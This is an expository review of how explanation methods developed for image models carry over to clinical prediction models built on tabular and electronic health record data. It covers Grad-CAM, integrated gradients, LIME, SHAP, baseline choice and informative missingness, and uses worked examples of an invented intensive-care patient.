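# Explaining and correcting prediction models built on tabular and electronic health record data: which image-based methods carry over

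## Clinical records, prediction models and the explanation tools made for images

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient and returns the probability of some event, such as death in hospital or a heart attack within three years. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, distinguish this from diagnosis, in which the model helps doctors detect a disease that is usually already present. Images are more common in diagnosis, whereas text and electronic health records made up the largest share of the 89 risk prediction publications they reviewed. An electronic health record is the running file of laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions, procedures and diagnoses that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient.

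Researchers used photographs to develop many of the best-known tools for explaining and correcting neural networks, and later applied those tools to medicine. Photographs and health records have little in common, so a tool that works on one may fail on the other, or may run without an error and produce meaningless results.

### One patient in three forms

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes arrives in intensive care with pneumonia. Six hours after admission, a model estimates her risk of dying in hospital. By then, staff have measured her heart rate, her mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat), her creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) and her lactate (which often rises when tissues run short of oxygen). They have also started noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

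The simplest form of her record is a row in a table. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which each row is a patient or an encounter and each column is a clinical variable.

| Age | Sex | Diabetes | Highest heart rate | Lowest arterial pressure (mmHg) | Highest creatinine (mg/dL) | Highest lactate (mmol/L) | Noradrenaline |
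|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | F | yes | 118 | 55 | 2.1 | 4.2 | yes |

Someone chose these columns, and summarizing measurements as "highest" and "lowest" loses the order of events. The row doesn't show whether her pressure fell before or after the drug.

A grid of time by variable keeps more information. To build one, analysts select the variables, divide the hospital stay into equal intervals, merge values that fall in the same interval and fill the gaps. In the grid below, values in brackets repeat the last measurement.

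| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 118 | (118) | 104 | (104) | (104) | 96 |
| Arterial pressure | 62 | 55 | 68 | (68) | (68) | 71 |
| Creatinine | 2.1 | (2.1) | (2.1) | (2.1) | (2.1) | (2.1) |
| Lactate | 4.2 | (4.2) | (4.2) | 2.6 | (2.6) | (2.6) |

Only 10 of the 24 cells hold a measurement. A real unit records vital signs far more often, but blood tests leave gaps like these.

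The record can also stay a sequence of events, each with a time, a type and, where there is one, a value.

| Time | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years earlier | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | |
| 0:00 | Admission to intensive care | |
| 0:05 | Heart rate | 118 |
| 0:05 | Arterial pressure | 62 |
| 0:20 | Creatinine | 2.1 |
| 0:20 | Lactate | 4.2 |
| 1:10 | Arterial pressure | 55 |
| 1:15 | Noradrenaline started | |
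| 2:30 | Heart rate | 104 |
| 2:30 | Arterial pressure | 68 |
| 3:40 | Lactate | 2.6 |
| 5:10 | Heart rate | 96 |
| 5:10 | Arterial pressure | 71 |

The record now shows that her pressure reached 55 and that the drug followed five minutes later. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, argue for this form because analysts don't have to fill in gaps or choose variables early, and both steps can introduce bias. They also point out that events with the same time stamp have no order, yet many models need one. Listing heart rate before pressure at 0:05, for example, creates a sequence that never took place.

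Researchers can test methods on real records from a few public collections. MIMIC comes from a hospital in Boston. MIMIC-III covers about 40,000 critical-care patients, according to *CORE-BEHRT* (2024), and MIMIC-IV has more than 200,000 patients and 400,000 hospital stays. Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, used MIMIC-IV without cleaning it and mention that some discharge dates precede admission. eICU gathers intensive-care stays from many American hospitals, so researchers can check whether a model built at one hospital works at another. INSPECT, from Stanford, pairs chest scans of patients examined for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) with their health records.

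### The models

Many of these models calculate in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 20% risk of death means odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.4, while a 50% risk means log-odds of zero.

Logistic regression gives every column a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values and a constant, and takes the sum as the log-odds. Suppose the weight for lactate is 0.3 per mmol/L. The woman's lactate of 4.2 then adds 0.66 more than a lactate of 2.0 would. That difference would raise a risk of 10% to about 18%, and a risk of 50% to about 66%. The same contribution in log-odds can therefore add eight percentage points or sixteen, which is easy to forget when an explanation method's results are given on the log-odds scale.

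A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve, so risk can rise at both very low and very high heart rates. An analyst can plot each curve separately and redraw any they distrust.

A gradient-boosted model is made of many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the columns (is lactate above 3.5? is age above 65?) that ends in a number. The training program adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) treats XGBoost, a popular program of this kind, as the current state of practice for clinical tables, and sets it to 500 trees with up to six questions in a row. Each tree can then end in up to 64 different numbers, so the whole model can hold up to 32,000. Nobody can understand a model of that size by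 reading it, and an attribution method offers a substitute.

Researchers commonly compare models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. For a model that predicts death, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it would not change if a fault added 3 to every patient's log-odds, even though all the predicted risks would be wrong.

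BEHRT, MOTOR and ETHOS are neural networks for event sequences that use the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *BEHRT*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) treated each diagnosis as a word, each visit as a sentence and the medical history as a document. They hid some of the diagnoses in the records of 1.6 million British patients, trained the network to fill them in, and then had it predict future diagnoses from a list of 301. The only inputs were diagnoses and age, so BEHRT would have left out all the measurements and the noradrenaline from the invented patient's six hours. Researchers therefore still have to choose which variables to include when they use a sequence model.

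*MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on up to 55 million patient records to predict the time until various codes next appeared, with 8,192 prediction tasks. To predict something new, such as the time to a heart attack, an analyst can leave the network unchanged and fit only a small final layer.

ETHOS, a model by Renc and colleagues, generates possible futures event by event, and a user estimates the risk of an outcome from these simulated timelines. It represents numbers by decile. All results of a test are sorted from lowest to highest and split into ten groups of about equal size, so a lactate of 4.2 becomes a code for the test followed by a code for the result's group. Time intervals also get codes. For predicting death in intensive care, Renc and colleagues report an AUC of 0.927 on 7,483 admissions, 7% of which ended in death. The best published figure they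 found was 0.918, from XGBoost, but that study selected patients differently and the confidence intervals overlap, so it is unclear which model is better.

More training data has not made this type of model the best at every task either. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained one, Comet, on the records of 118 million patients. It generally matched or beat models made for a single task, but among patients treated for high blood lipids it did worse than those models on every diagnosis they tested. Most of the authors work for Epic, the company that runs the database. As of 2026, researchers still use the older models as baselines. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) compares its new sequence model with XGBoost and MOTOR on MIMIC-IV and on records from Columbia University's hospital.

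Tabular foundation models work with a single row per patient. Most deep networks for health-record tables must be trained anew for each outcome, according to *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026). TabPFN is the best-known exception. As Hu and Ghelichi (2026) describe in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, the user supplies labelled rows, such as past patients with known outcomes, along with the new patient's row, and the network returns a prediction without changing its weights. Its developers trained it beforehand on artificial tables. A TabPFN prediction therefore depends on the past patients supplied as well as the new patient's own values, and an attribution that scores only her columns leaves out the past patients' influence.

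The newest version, TabPFN-3.5, dates from September 2026. According to the developer's own technical report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns in the first version, and ranks above boosted trees on standard benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, it matched carefully tuned conventional neural networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but they did better on large tables, on data from a later period than the training data, and on data from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. These results deserve more weight than the ranking on standard benchmarks because clinical models are used on later patients and in new hospitals.

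An independent test suggests that such networks may be simpler than they look. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) ran eight of them on 171 datasets, including MIMIC-III and eICU, and replaced half of each network's processing blocks with a simple linear map. The median loss in AUC was at most 0.002. Removing the blocks without replacing them made most of the networks collapse, so the blocks do contribute, but a linear map can do most of what they do.

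### The tools from image research

A heatmap method takes a trained model and one picture and assigns a number to every pixel. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual display, in which one colour marks pixels that raise the model's score and another marks pixels that lower it. Some methods compute how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging these sensitivities along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Other methods cover part of the picture and record the drop in the score. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to mark whole regions. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" covers only the cat. Shapley values, which come from game theory, compare many combinations of present and absent features and divide the score among the features accordingly.

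A heatmap uses colours to show a feature attribution, which is a list with one number per input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution this way for both tree ensembles and neural networks. For the invented patient, the list would have one number for creatinine, one for age, and so on.

Deletion tests check such a list by removing the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels from the picture, a few at a time, and plotting the model's score as they disappear. A steep fall is evidence that the heatmap is accurate. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the result as the average change in the prediction. In a variant that takes more computation, researchers also retrain the model on the damaged pictures.

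People rarely think in pixels, so concept vectors are an attempt to explain image models through concepts people recognize. The researcher runs two sets of pictures through the network, for example with and without stripes. The method then finds a direction in the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its answer) that separates the two sets. The researcher can measure whether a step in the "striped" direction raises the score for "zebra". Sparse autoencoders, a more recent technique, produce candidate directions without anyone naming a concept first.

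Explanation-guided training changes the model. Experts mark the regions of each training image that should affect the prediction, and the training program penalises the network when its heatmap highlights areas outside them. The new model may or may not predict as well as the old one.

### Faithful, plausible, aligned

Doctors order lactate tests for patients who already worry them. Suppose a model learns from this to predict higher risk whenever a record contains a lactate result, whatever the value. An attribution that ranks "high lactate" first will be wrong, though it will satisfy most intensive-care doctors. The correct attribution ranks "lactate test ordered" first, which will puzzle them.

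The attribution that satisfies the doctors is plausible, meaning that it matches what a clinician expects. The puzzling one is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. Assessing plausibility requires a clinician's opinion, but faithfulness has to be tested with experiments on the model.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any simple account of a complex model leaves something out, as Jin and colleagues note about explanation in general. It also depends on what a method is meant to measure. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since each method rests on different assumptions, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent. That is a reasonable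 point, but a user who is given two differing explanations and keeps the one that makes clinical sense has chosen by plausibility and learned little about the model.

Alignment here means agreement between what a model relies on and clinical knowledge, together with the methods that check or enforce this agreement. Elsewhere in AI research, the word usually refers to making systems act as people intend. Alignment is a property of the model, whereas plausibility is a property of the explanation. The lactate model is arguably poorly aligned, since ordering a test does not cause illness, and the plausible attribution hides this. Judging alignment from an attribution requires first establishing that the attribution is faithful. A poorly aligned model may still predict well, because the doctors' habit of ordering the test may be an excellent predictor in the hospital where the model learned it,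 and because clinical knowledge also has gaps.

All of these tools include steps designed for images. Covering a patch with grey assumes that grey is neutral, but creatinine has no obvious neutral value. If a deletion test removes the woman's low blood pressure but leaves the noradrenaline that doctors gave her to treat it, the remaining record describes a kind of patient doctors rarely see. Experts can circle a tumour because neighbouring pixels belong to the same object, but two columns of a table may be adjacent only because someone typed them in that order. We therefore need to work out which steps of each tool depend on having an image, and what can replace them when the input is a row, a grid or a sequence of events.

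## What a highlighted feature means in an image and in a table

Grad-CAM, the heatmap method that marks whole regions, relies heavily on an image's layout. Examining its steps shows which could work on a patient's record.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture. Each filter covers a patch of neighbouring pixels, say three by three, and returns a high value where the patch contains the pattern it has learned, such as an edge. These values form a grid called a feature map. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so its values depend on larger patches of the picture, and the last convolutional layer may respond to parts of objects, such as an ear. Its maps are coarse, but the top left cell still corresponds to the top left of the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016)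 uses this layer because the fully connected layers that often follow it do not preserve position.

Grad-CAM first computes how much the score *y* for a class, such as "dog", would change if one cell of feature map Aₖ rose slightly. It averages these sensitivities over all Z cells of the map, which gives the map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

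L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

In an invented example, a network that detects pneumonia has only two feature maps, each with four cells.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (weight 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Map 2 (weight −0.2) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |

The last step enlarges this small grid to the size of the picture and fills in the pixels between cell centres by interpolation. A pixel halfway between the centres of the two right-hand cells gets 1.4, although the network never computed a value for that pixel.

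The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had maps of 14 by 14 cells. To test the heatmaps on photographs, they drew a box around the largest bright region and compared it with the true position of the object. For one standard network, the box or the label was wrong in 56.5% of cases, a lower error rate than the three rival methods had. The network's label was wrong in 30.4% of cases. Selvaraju and colleagues also noticed that a map can highlight a cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other kind.

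### Which steps need neighbouring pixels

Sensitivities and ReLU make sense for any set of numbers, but the other steps depend on the input being an image. Convolution relies on neighbouring inputs forming patterns together. Giving each map one weight makes sense only if a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, as an ear does in a photograph. Enlargement makes sense only if a pixel between two important cells is probably important too.

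A table row meets none of these conditions. In the row for the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia, the first columns are age, sex, diabetes and highest heart rate. A filter three columns wide would cover age, sex and diabetes, then move one column along and test for the same pattern in sex, diabetes and heart rate. Sorting the columns alphabetically would change these groups without changing the data. Interpolation between columns makes even less sense, because no measurement lies halfway between creatinine and lactate.

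Shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it unrecognizable, whereas logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees work equally well with the columns in any order. Grad-CAM cannot run on the trees because they have no feature maps and no gradients with respect to their inputs.

ReLU would run on a table, but it would discard information that doctors want. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because negative cells in a photograph probably belong to some other object. In a model that predicts death, negative contributions come instead from reassuring values, such as a normal lactate.

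A grid of time by variable is a mixed case, since the hours have a real order and the variables do not. A network can slide its filters along the time axis only, with each filter covering all the variables. Grad-CAM would then produce one number per time interval, so it could mark the second hour of the woman's stay as important but could not show whether her blood pressure or her heart rate was responsible.

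### Turning a table into a picture

Some researchers have tried to give tables the layout they lack. DeepInsight, which Alok Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns each row into an image that a convolutional network can process. It places columns close together if their values are similar across the training patients. Each column keeps the same position for every patient, and the patient's value sets the brightness of the pixel. A later method, the Image Generator for Tabular Data (2021), gives each column its own pixel and swaps columns between pixels to make the distances between pixels match the differences between columns as closely as possible.

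These pictures tend to place columns that rise and fall together near each other, so a bright patch means the network responds to something in a group of related columns, but it doesn't show which column. For example, the liver enzymes ALT and AST usually rise together, so the layout would tend to put them close together. If the network used only AST, the enlarged heatmap would also highlight ALT and any empty pixels between them.

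The layout can also separate columns that carry much the same information. Laboratories calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, from creatinine, age and sex. The eGFR falls as creatinine rises, so a layout that groups columns with similar values will put the two far apart. A heatmap might then show two bright spots for what is largely one piece of information.

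DeepInsight's layout depends on the training patients and often on a random starting point, so a column may have different neighbours in two versions of the same model. An analyst can avoid this problem by computing attributions for the columns directly, for example with Shapley values, and the image then adds nothing to the explanation.

### The case against heatmaps

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) includes a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". The first covers the snout and a paw, which seems sensible, but the second looks almost identical. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) reprint the pictures in *Semantic match* and conclude that a heatmap shows which part of the image the model uses, but not what the model recognizes there.

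Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), were among several researchers who warned that a plausible explanation may prove spurious on closer inspection. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023), describe how this could happen. A doctor sees a heatmap that highlights fat in the liver, knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition, and assumes that the model has learned to detect it, although the heatmap shows only locations.

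*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022) measured how often heatmaps point to the right place. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of test X-rays, and three others outlined them independently to provide a human standard. The researchers ran seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and scored them on overlap and hits. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. A hit means only that the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the radiologists' outline. One heatmap for fluid around the lung scored a hit with an overlap of 0.08.

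Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists' and its overlap was about a quarter lower, or 76% lower for lung lesions. The network detected support devices, such as tubes, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the brightest point fell on the device only about 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). Radiologists also disagree about outlines, and their best average overlap for any finding was 0.72.

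Results were worst for small or irregular findings, and Saporta and colleagues suspect that enlarging the map is the cause. Stretching a 14 by 14 map over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels makes each cell about 143 pixels wide, far too coarse to trace a small lesion.

A heatmap can be misplaced because the model used the wrong part of the X-ray, or because the model used the right part and the heatmap shows it incorrectly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these cases. Their benchmark tests plausibility, so a low score does not prove that a heatmap is unfaithful. But a doctor looking at a single heatmap can't tell the cases apart either, which supports the paper's advice not to use heatmaps to check which part of an image a model uses.

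*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* comes closer to testing faithfulness. It reports how well a prediction holds up when only the highlighted parts of a chest X-ray remain. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than the 0.683 for randomly selected pixels, while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. The researchers advise caution about this metric because some low-scoring methods, including Grad-CAM, produced more focused heatmaps. That is a weak reason, since a heatmap can look focused and still be unfaithful.

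Later work has found similar weaknesses with small findings. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that match X-rays with text, using 12,601 cases. The best model's maps scored a hit in 84% of pneumonia cases but in under 6% of cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung). A newer transformer, *CLARiTy* (2025), finds abnormalities without Grad-CAM and improves most on nodules and masses, the smallest findings. On masses, it scored 0.326, against 0.118 for a rival at the same resolution. The mapping method may therefore explain part of the earlier failure, but CLARiTy also uses a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the map.

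In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) reused the benchmark's X-rays to test general-purpose models. They laid a grid over each image, told the model which finding was present and asked which cell showed it most prominently. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time on average over nine findings, compared with 59.9% for the earlier Grad-CAM system and 80.1% for radiologists. The answers show whether a model can locate a finding it is told is present, but they don't explain a diagnosis, because nothing connects the chosen cell to how the model would have reached one.

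### The argument that tables are different

Cinà and colleagues accept the criticism of heatmaps but argue that critics have wrongly extended it from images to all data. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and only a pattern of many pixels can look like a dog's head. They call single inputs low-level features and patterns of inputs high-level features. In a table, the low-level features already have a meaning. A doctor can learn something from a systolic blood pressure of 180 even without the rest of the record. If an attribution ranks systolic pressure first, the doctor can consider whether the pressure justifies the predicted risk, and may reject the explanation if, for instance, a drug is causing the abnormal value.

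One of their illustrations is Pacmed Critical, a program that the Amsterdam University Medical Center was using in 2023 to predict problems after discharge from intensive care. It lists the features that contribute most to a patient's risk, with colours showing whether each one raises or lowers it. Giovanni Cinà, the first author, was affiliated with Pacmed and so had a commercial interest in the argument. This makes independent evidence more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the argument.

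The argument uses a diagram with two routes from a case to a human concept. In the first, a person looks at the case and applies the concept directly. In the second, the model processes the case, an attribution method produces an explanation, and the person translates that explanation into the concept. The two routes have a semantic match if they lead to the same concept. In the husky example, a person reads "dog's head" from the heatmap even when the label is "flute", so the translation fails.

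In a table, the column name gives the meaning of a low-level feature. Users need to test their interpretation of a high-level feature, even in a table. They write down what they think the explanation means, then check whether that meaning holds in every case with a similar explanation and whether every case in which it holds produces a similar explanation.

Cinà and colleagues mention creatinine and eGFR as a pair of columns whose combined values can indicate kidney damage. Suppose the invented patient's row also included eGFR. A formula widely used since 2021 converts her creatinine of 2.1 to an eGFR of about 25, which is low. If creatinine and eGFR received the two largest attributions, her doctor might conclude that the model has recognized chronic kidney disease, which usually means an eGFR below 60 for at least three months.

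To answer the first question, an analyst collects all patients in the test set with similar attributions, say 200, and checks their histories. If only 120 have chronic kidney disease, the doctor's interpretation is wrong for the other 80. Many of those 80 may have had healthy kidneys until that week, but they can't be distinguished from patients who have been ill for years using a row with only one value per test.

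For the second question, the analyst collects all test patients with chronic kidney disease, say 300. If only the same 120 have attributions like the woman's, the reading misses 180 patients. Some of them may have a creatinine that looks almost normal. A creatinine of 1.1 corresponds to an eGFR of about 93 in a man of 30 but about 51 in a woman of 80, and the model may respond weakly to the 80-year-old's values. The doctor should conclude only that the model gives weight to creatinine and eGFR here. The column names support that statement, but reading the attributions as chronic kidney disease fails both parts of the test.

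The test requires a definition of "similar", which the first paper does not give. In their later paper, Cinà and colleagues measure the distance between explanations and check whether the explanations lie close together and whether distance separates the cases that fit the hypothesis from those that do not. They use SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values.

Their only experiment on a table used artificial data with three columns. The first column raised the chance of the outcome when the third was 1 and lowered it when the third was 0. The hypothesis was that a negative value in the first column would receive a positive attribution whenever the third was 0. Distance separated the cases that fit the hypothesis from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.99, but the explanations were widely scattered. The researchers traced the scatter to the second column, which had no bearing on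 the hypothesis, and removed it from the distance. The median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09, and the AUC fell to 0.92. The change was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the first result. Researchers should define the distance in advance, because otherwise they could keep adjusting it until the test supported their hypothesis.

The most convincing experiment used two models that answer questions about a text. The researchers had trained one only on texts whose first sentence contained the answer, and the test correctly distinguished this biased model from the other. They also tested a network that judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with its neighbours. The network was right 91.5% of the time, but the shapes that determine the answer usually received less than half of the total attribution. Cinà and colleagues consider this proof that the network relied on spurious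 correlations, but that follows only if SHAP was faithful to the network, an assumption they list among their limitations.

### Where clinical features lose their fixed meaning

Neither paper includes an experiment on clinical records, so the claim about such records rests on argument. It is most convincing for direct measurements, but interpreting even those can depend on other columns. The woman's arterial pressure was 71 at the end of her six hours, after staff had started noradrenaline. The same pressure without the drug would be much more reassuring. A doctor who sees only "arterial pressure: 71" knows what was measured but needs the drug column to interpret it.

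Billing codes are less clear. A code for pulmonary embolism may mean that the patient has a clot, had one years ago, or needed a scan to rule one out. The code's official definition is precise, but we cannot tell from it which of these happened, so an attribution to the code is ambiguous in the same way.

Derived scores hide information differently. The SOFA score, common in intensive care, adds points from 0 to 4 for each of six organ systems. A total of 8 can mean complete failure of two systems or moderate trouble in four. If SOFA ranks first in an attribution, the reader knows that organ failure influences the model's output but not which organs are failing. Using the six components as separate columns would solve this.

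The features in a learned representation have no names. The input to MOTOR's final layer, for example, is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the record. An attribution to the 212th number is as uninformative as an attribution to a single pixel. An analyst can recover named features by tracing the prediction back to the original codes, although the codes may still be ambiguous.

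Cinà and colleagues recognize some of these limits. They place time series between images and tables, because a single value may be clear while how it changes over time is hard to interpret. They also note that a match depends on the user's training, since "highest lactate" means more to an intensive-care doctor than to a patient.

They also state that a semantic match has nothing to do with whether the importance given to a feature is sensible, and that an explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose noradrenaline ranks first for the woman with pneumonia. Her doctors know what the drug does, but not why the model ranks it first. The model may have learned that patients who need it are in shock, or that one hospital in the training data used it more often and also had more deaths. The attribution could be the same in both cases, but data from hospitals with different prescribing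 habits might help her doctors tell them apart.

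## Replacing a value: baselines, missing tests and time

Most attribution methods calculate how much noradrenaline contributes to the woman's predicted risk by comparing the prediction with one for the same patient without the drug. An analyst can do this by changing "yes" to "no" in the drug's column. Creatinine is harder because everyone has some in their blood and the model needs a number in the column, so the analyst has to choose one to stand for "absent". This number, the baseline, partly determines the contribution calculated for creatinine.

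Image researchers usually paint pixels black or grey, or blur them. Anyone can see whether a grey patch hides a dog's head. But even in an image, the replacement can carry meaning. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so a black patch over the lung could resemble a pneumothorax.

No number hides a clinical measurement in the same way. Users of integrated gradients often set the baseline to zero, as Jin and colleagues note, but an arterial pressure of zero means the heart has stopped. Many programs first standardize each column by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so zero represents the average training patient. In intensive care that patient is ill, so the attribution explains how one ill patient differs from the others. In a yes-or-no column, such as a diabetes diagnosis, the average might be 0.3, a value no patient can have.

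### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For a model f, a patient's record x and a baseline record x′, the attribution to column i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The program starts at the baseline record (α = 0) and moves every column in a straight line to the patient's real values (α = 1). Along the way it calculates how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in column i. The integral averages these sensitivities, and multiplying the average by the column's total change gives the column's contribution. In practice the program replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5%, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

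The averaging matters when a model's response levels off. Suppose the predicted risk rises with lactate up to 10 mmol/L and then stays flat. For a patient with a lactate of 12 mmol/L, the sensitivity is zero, so a method that used only the sensitivity at the real record would attribute nothing to lactate. Integrated gradients also includes the sensitivity at lower values, where the predicted risk rises with lactate. The attributions for all columns add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

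Completeness does not protect the result from a poor baseline. Take a toy model whose risk score depends only on potassium, K, in mmol/L:

f(K) = (K − 4)²

The score is lowest at 4 and rises in both directions. This roughly matches how doctors think about potassium, since low and high levels can both disturb the heart's rhythm. A patient has a potassium of 3.0 and therefore a score of 1. With only one column, completeness means the attribution equals 1 minus the score at the baseline. The last two rows of the table assume training patients with a mean potassium of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

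| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution to a potassium of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −15 |
| 4.0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean potassium, 4.2 | 0.04 | +0.96 |
| Every training patient in turn, averaged | 0.40 | +0.60 |

The attribution of −15 compares this patient with someone who has no potassium at all and could not be alive. The arithmetic is correct, but a doctor might conclude that low potassium protects the patient. The attribution of 0 arises because 3.0 and 5.0 are equally far from 4 and equally risky. The score falls by 1 and then rises by 1 on the way from 5 to 3, and because the two changes cancel, a doctor might wrongly conclude that the model ignores potassium.

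The last two rows both compare her with "the average patient", but they differ by more than a third. A patient with mean potassium has a score close to zero. Real patients lie on both sides of the mean, many well away from 4, so their average score is ten times higher.

The baseline of 4.0 probably comes closest to showing what a doctor would want to know, which is how much this potassium level adds to the risk compared with a healthy one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out that most networks have a baseline with a prediction near zero, and in a risk model that would be a healthy person. Other purposes call for other baselines. If an alarm has just gone off, the patient's own values from the day before would help explain why it went off now. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices alongside every attribution. A clinical display could do this in a few words,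 such as "compared with a potassium of 4.0".

Integrated gradients does not apply directly to gradient-boosted trees, because their predictions change in steps. If a tree splits only on whether lactate is above 3.5, its output is the same at 3.6 and 4.2 and jumps at 3.5. The sensitivity is zero everywhere except at 3.5, where it is undefined. Averaging the zeros gives every column an attribution of zero, even when the patient's risk is far above the risk at the baseline, so completeness fails. Analysts working with XGBoost usually use Shapley values instead, because these require only predictions.

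### LIME

LIME also needs only predictions, so it works on any model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It approximates the model near one case with a simple linear model and uses the linear model's weights as the attributions.

The program divides a photograph into patches of similar, adjacent pixels. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the original model's score based on which patches are visible. Copies that keep more of the photograph count more in the fit. A patch gets a large weight if the score tends to be higher when the patch is visible.

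A table has no image patches to grey out, so the standard LIME program generates artificial rows instead. By default, it splits each numeric column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training patients. It fills every column of an artificial row at random, following the frequencies in the training data, and records whether each new value falls in the same range as the patient's. It then fits the linear model to these yes-or-no values, so a numeric value counts as "absent" when it falls in any of the other three ranges.

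This loses clinically important detail. Among the training patients described above, the lowest quarter of potassium values ends at about 3.8, so it includes patients with values of 3.0 and 3.7. The toy model scores these patients 1 and 0.09, but LIME would give potassium almost the same weight for both. The program also draws the values in each column separately, so it can generate patients with combinations of values that never occur.

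### Tests that nobody ordered

Deleting a measurement such as a lactate result from a patient's record leaves a record that still looks normal, whereas covering part of a photograph with a grey patch makes it look damaged. The altered record resembles that of a patient whose doctors saw no reason to order the test, and the model may have learned that such patients usually do well.

In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (*BMJ*, 2018), Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber studied 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving for three years, regardless of the result. They also compared the results of 174 tests with their timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors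 repeated the test. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result for 118 of the 174 tests (68%).

A likely reason is that doctors rarely order a blood test at three in the morning unless they are worried. The study's figures show that the timing of tests holds information a model can learn, but not how heavily a model with hundreds of columns relies on it, because the study took each test separately. Researchers call such patterns informative missingness, and they can cause problems when a model is moved to a hospital with different ordering habits.

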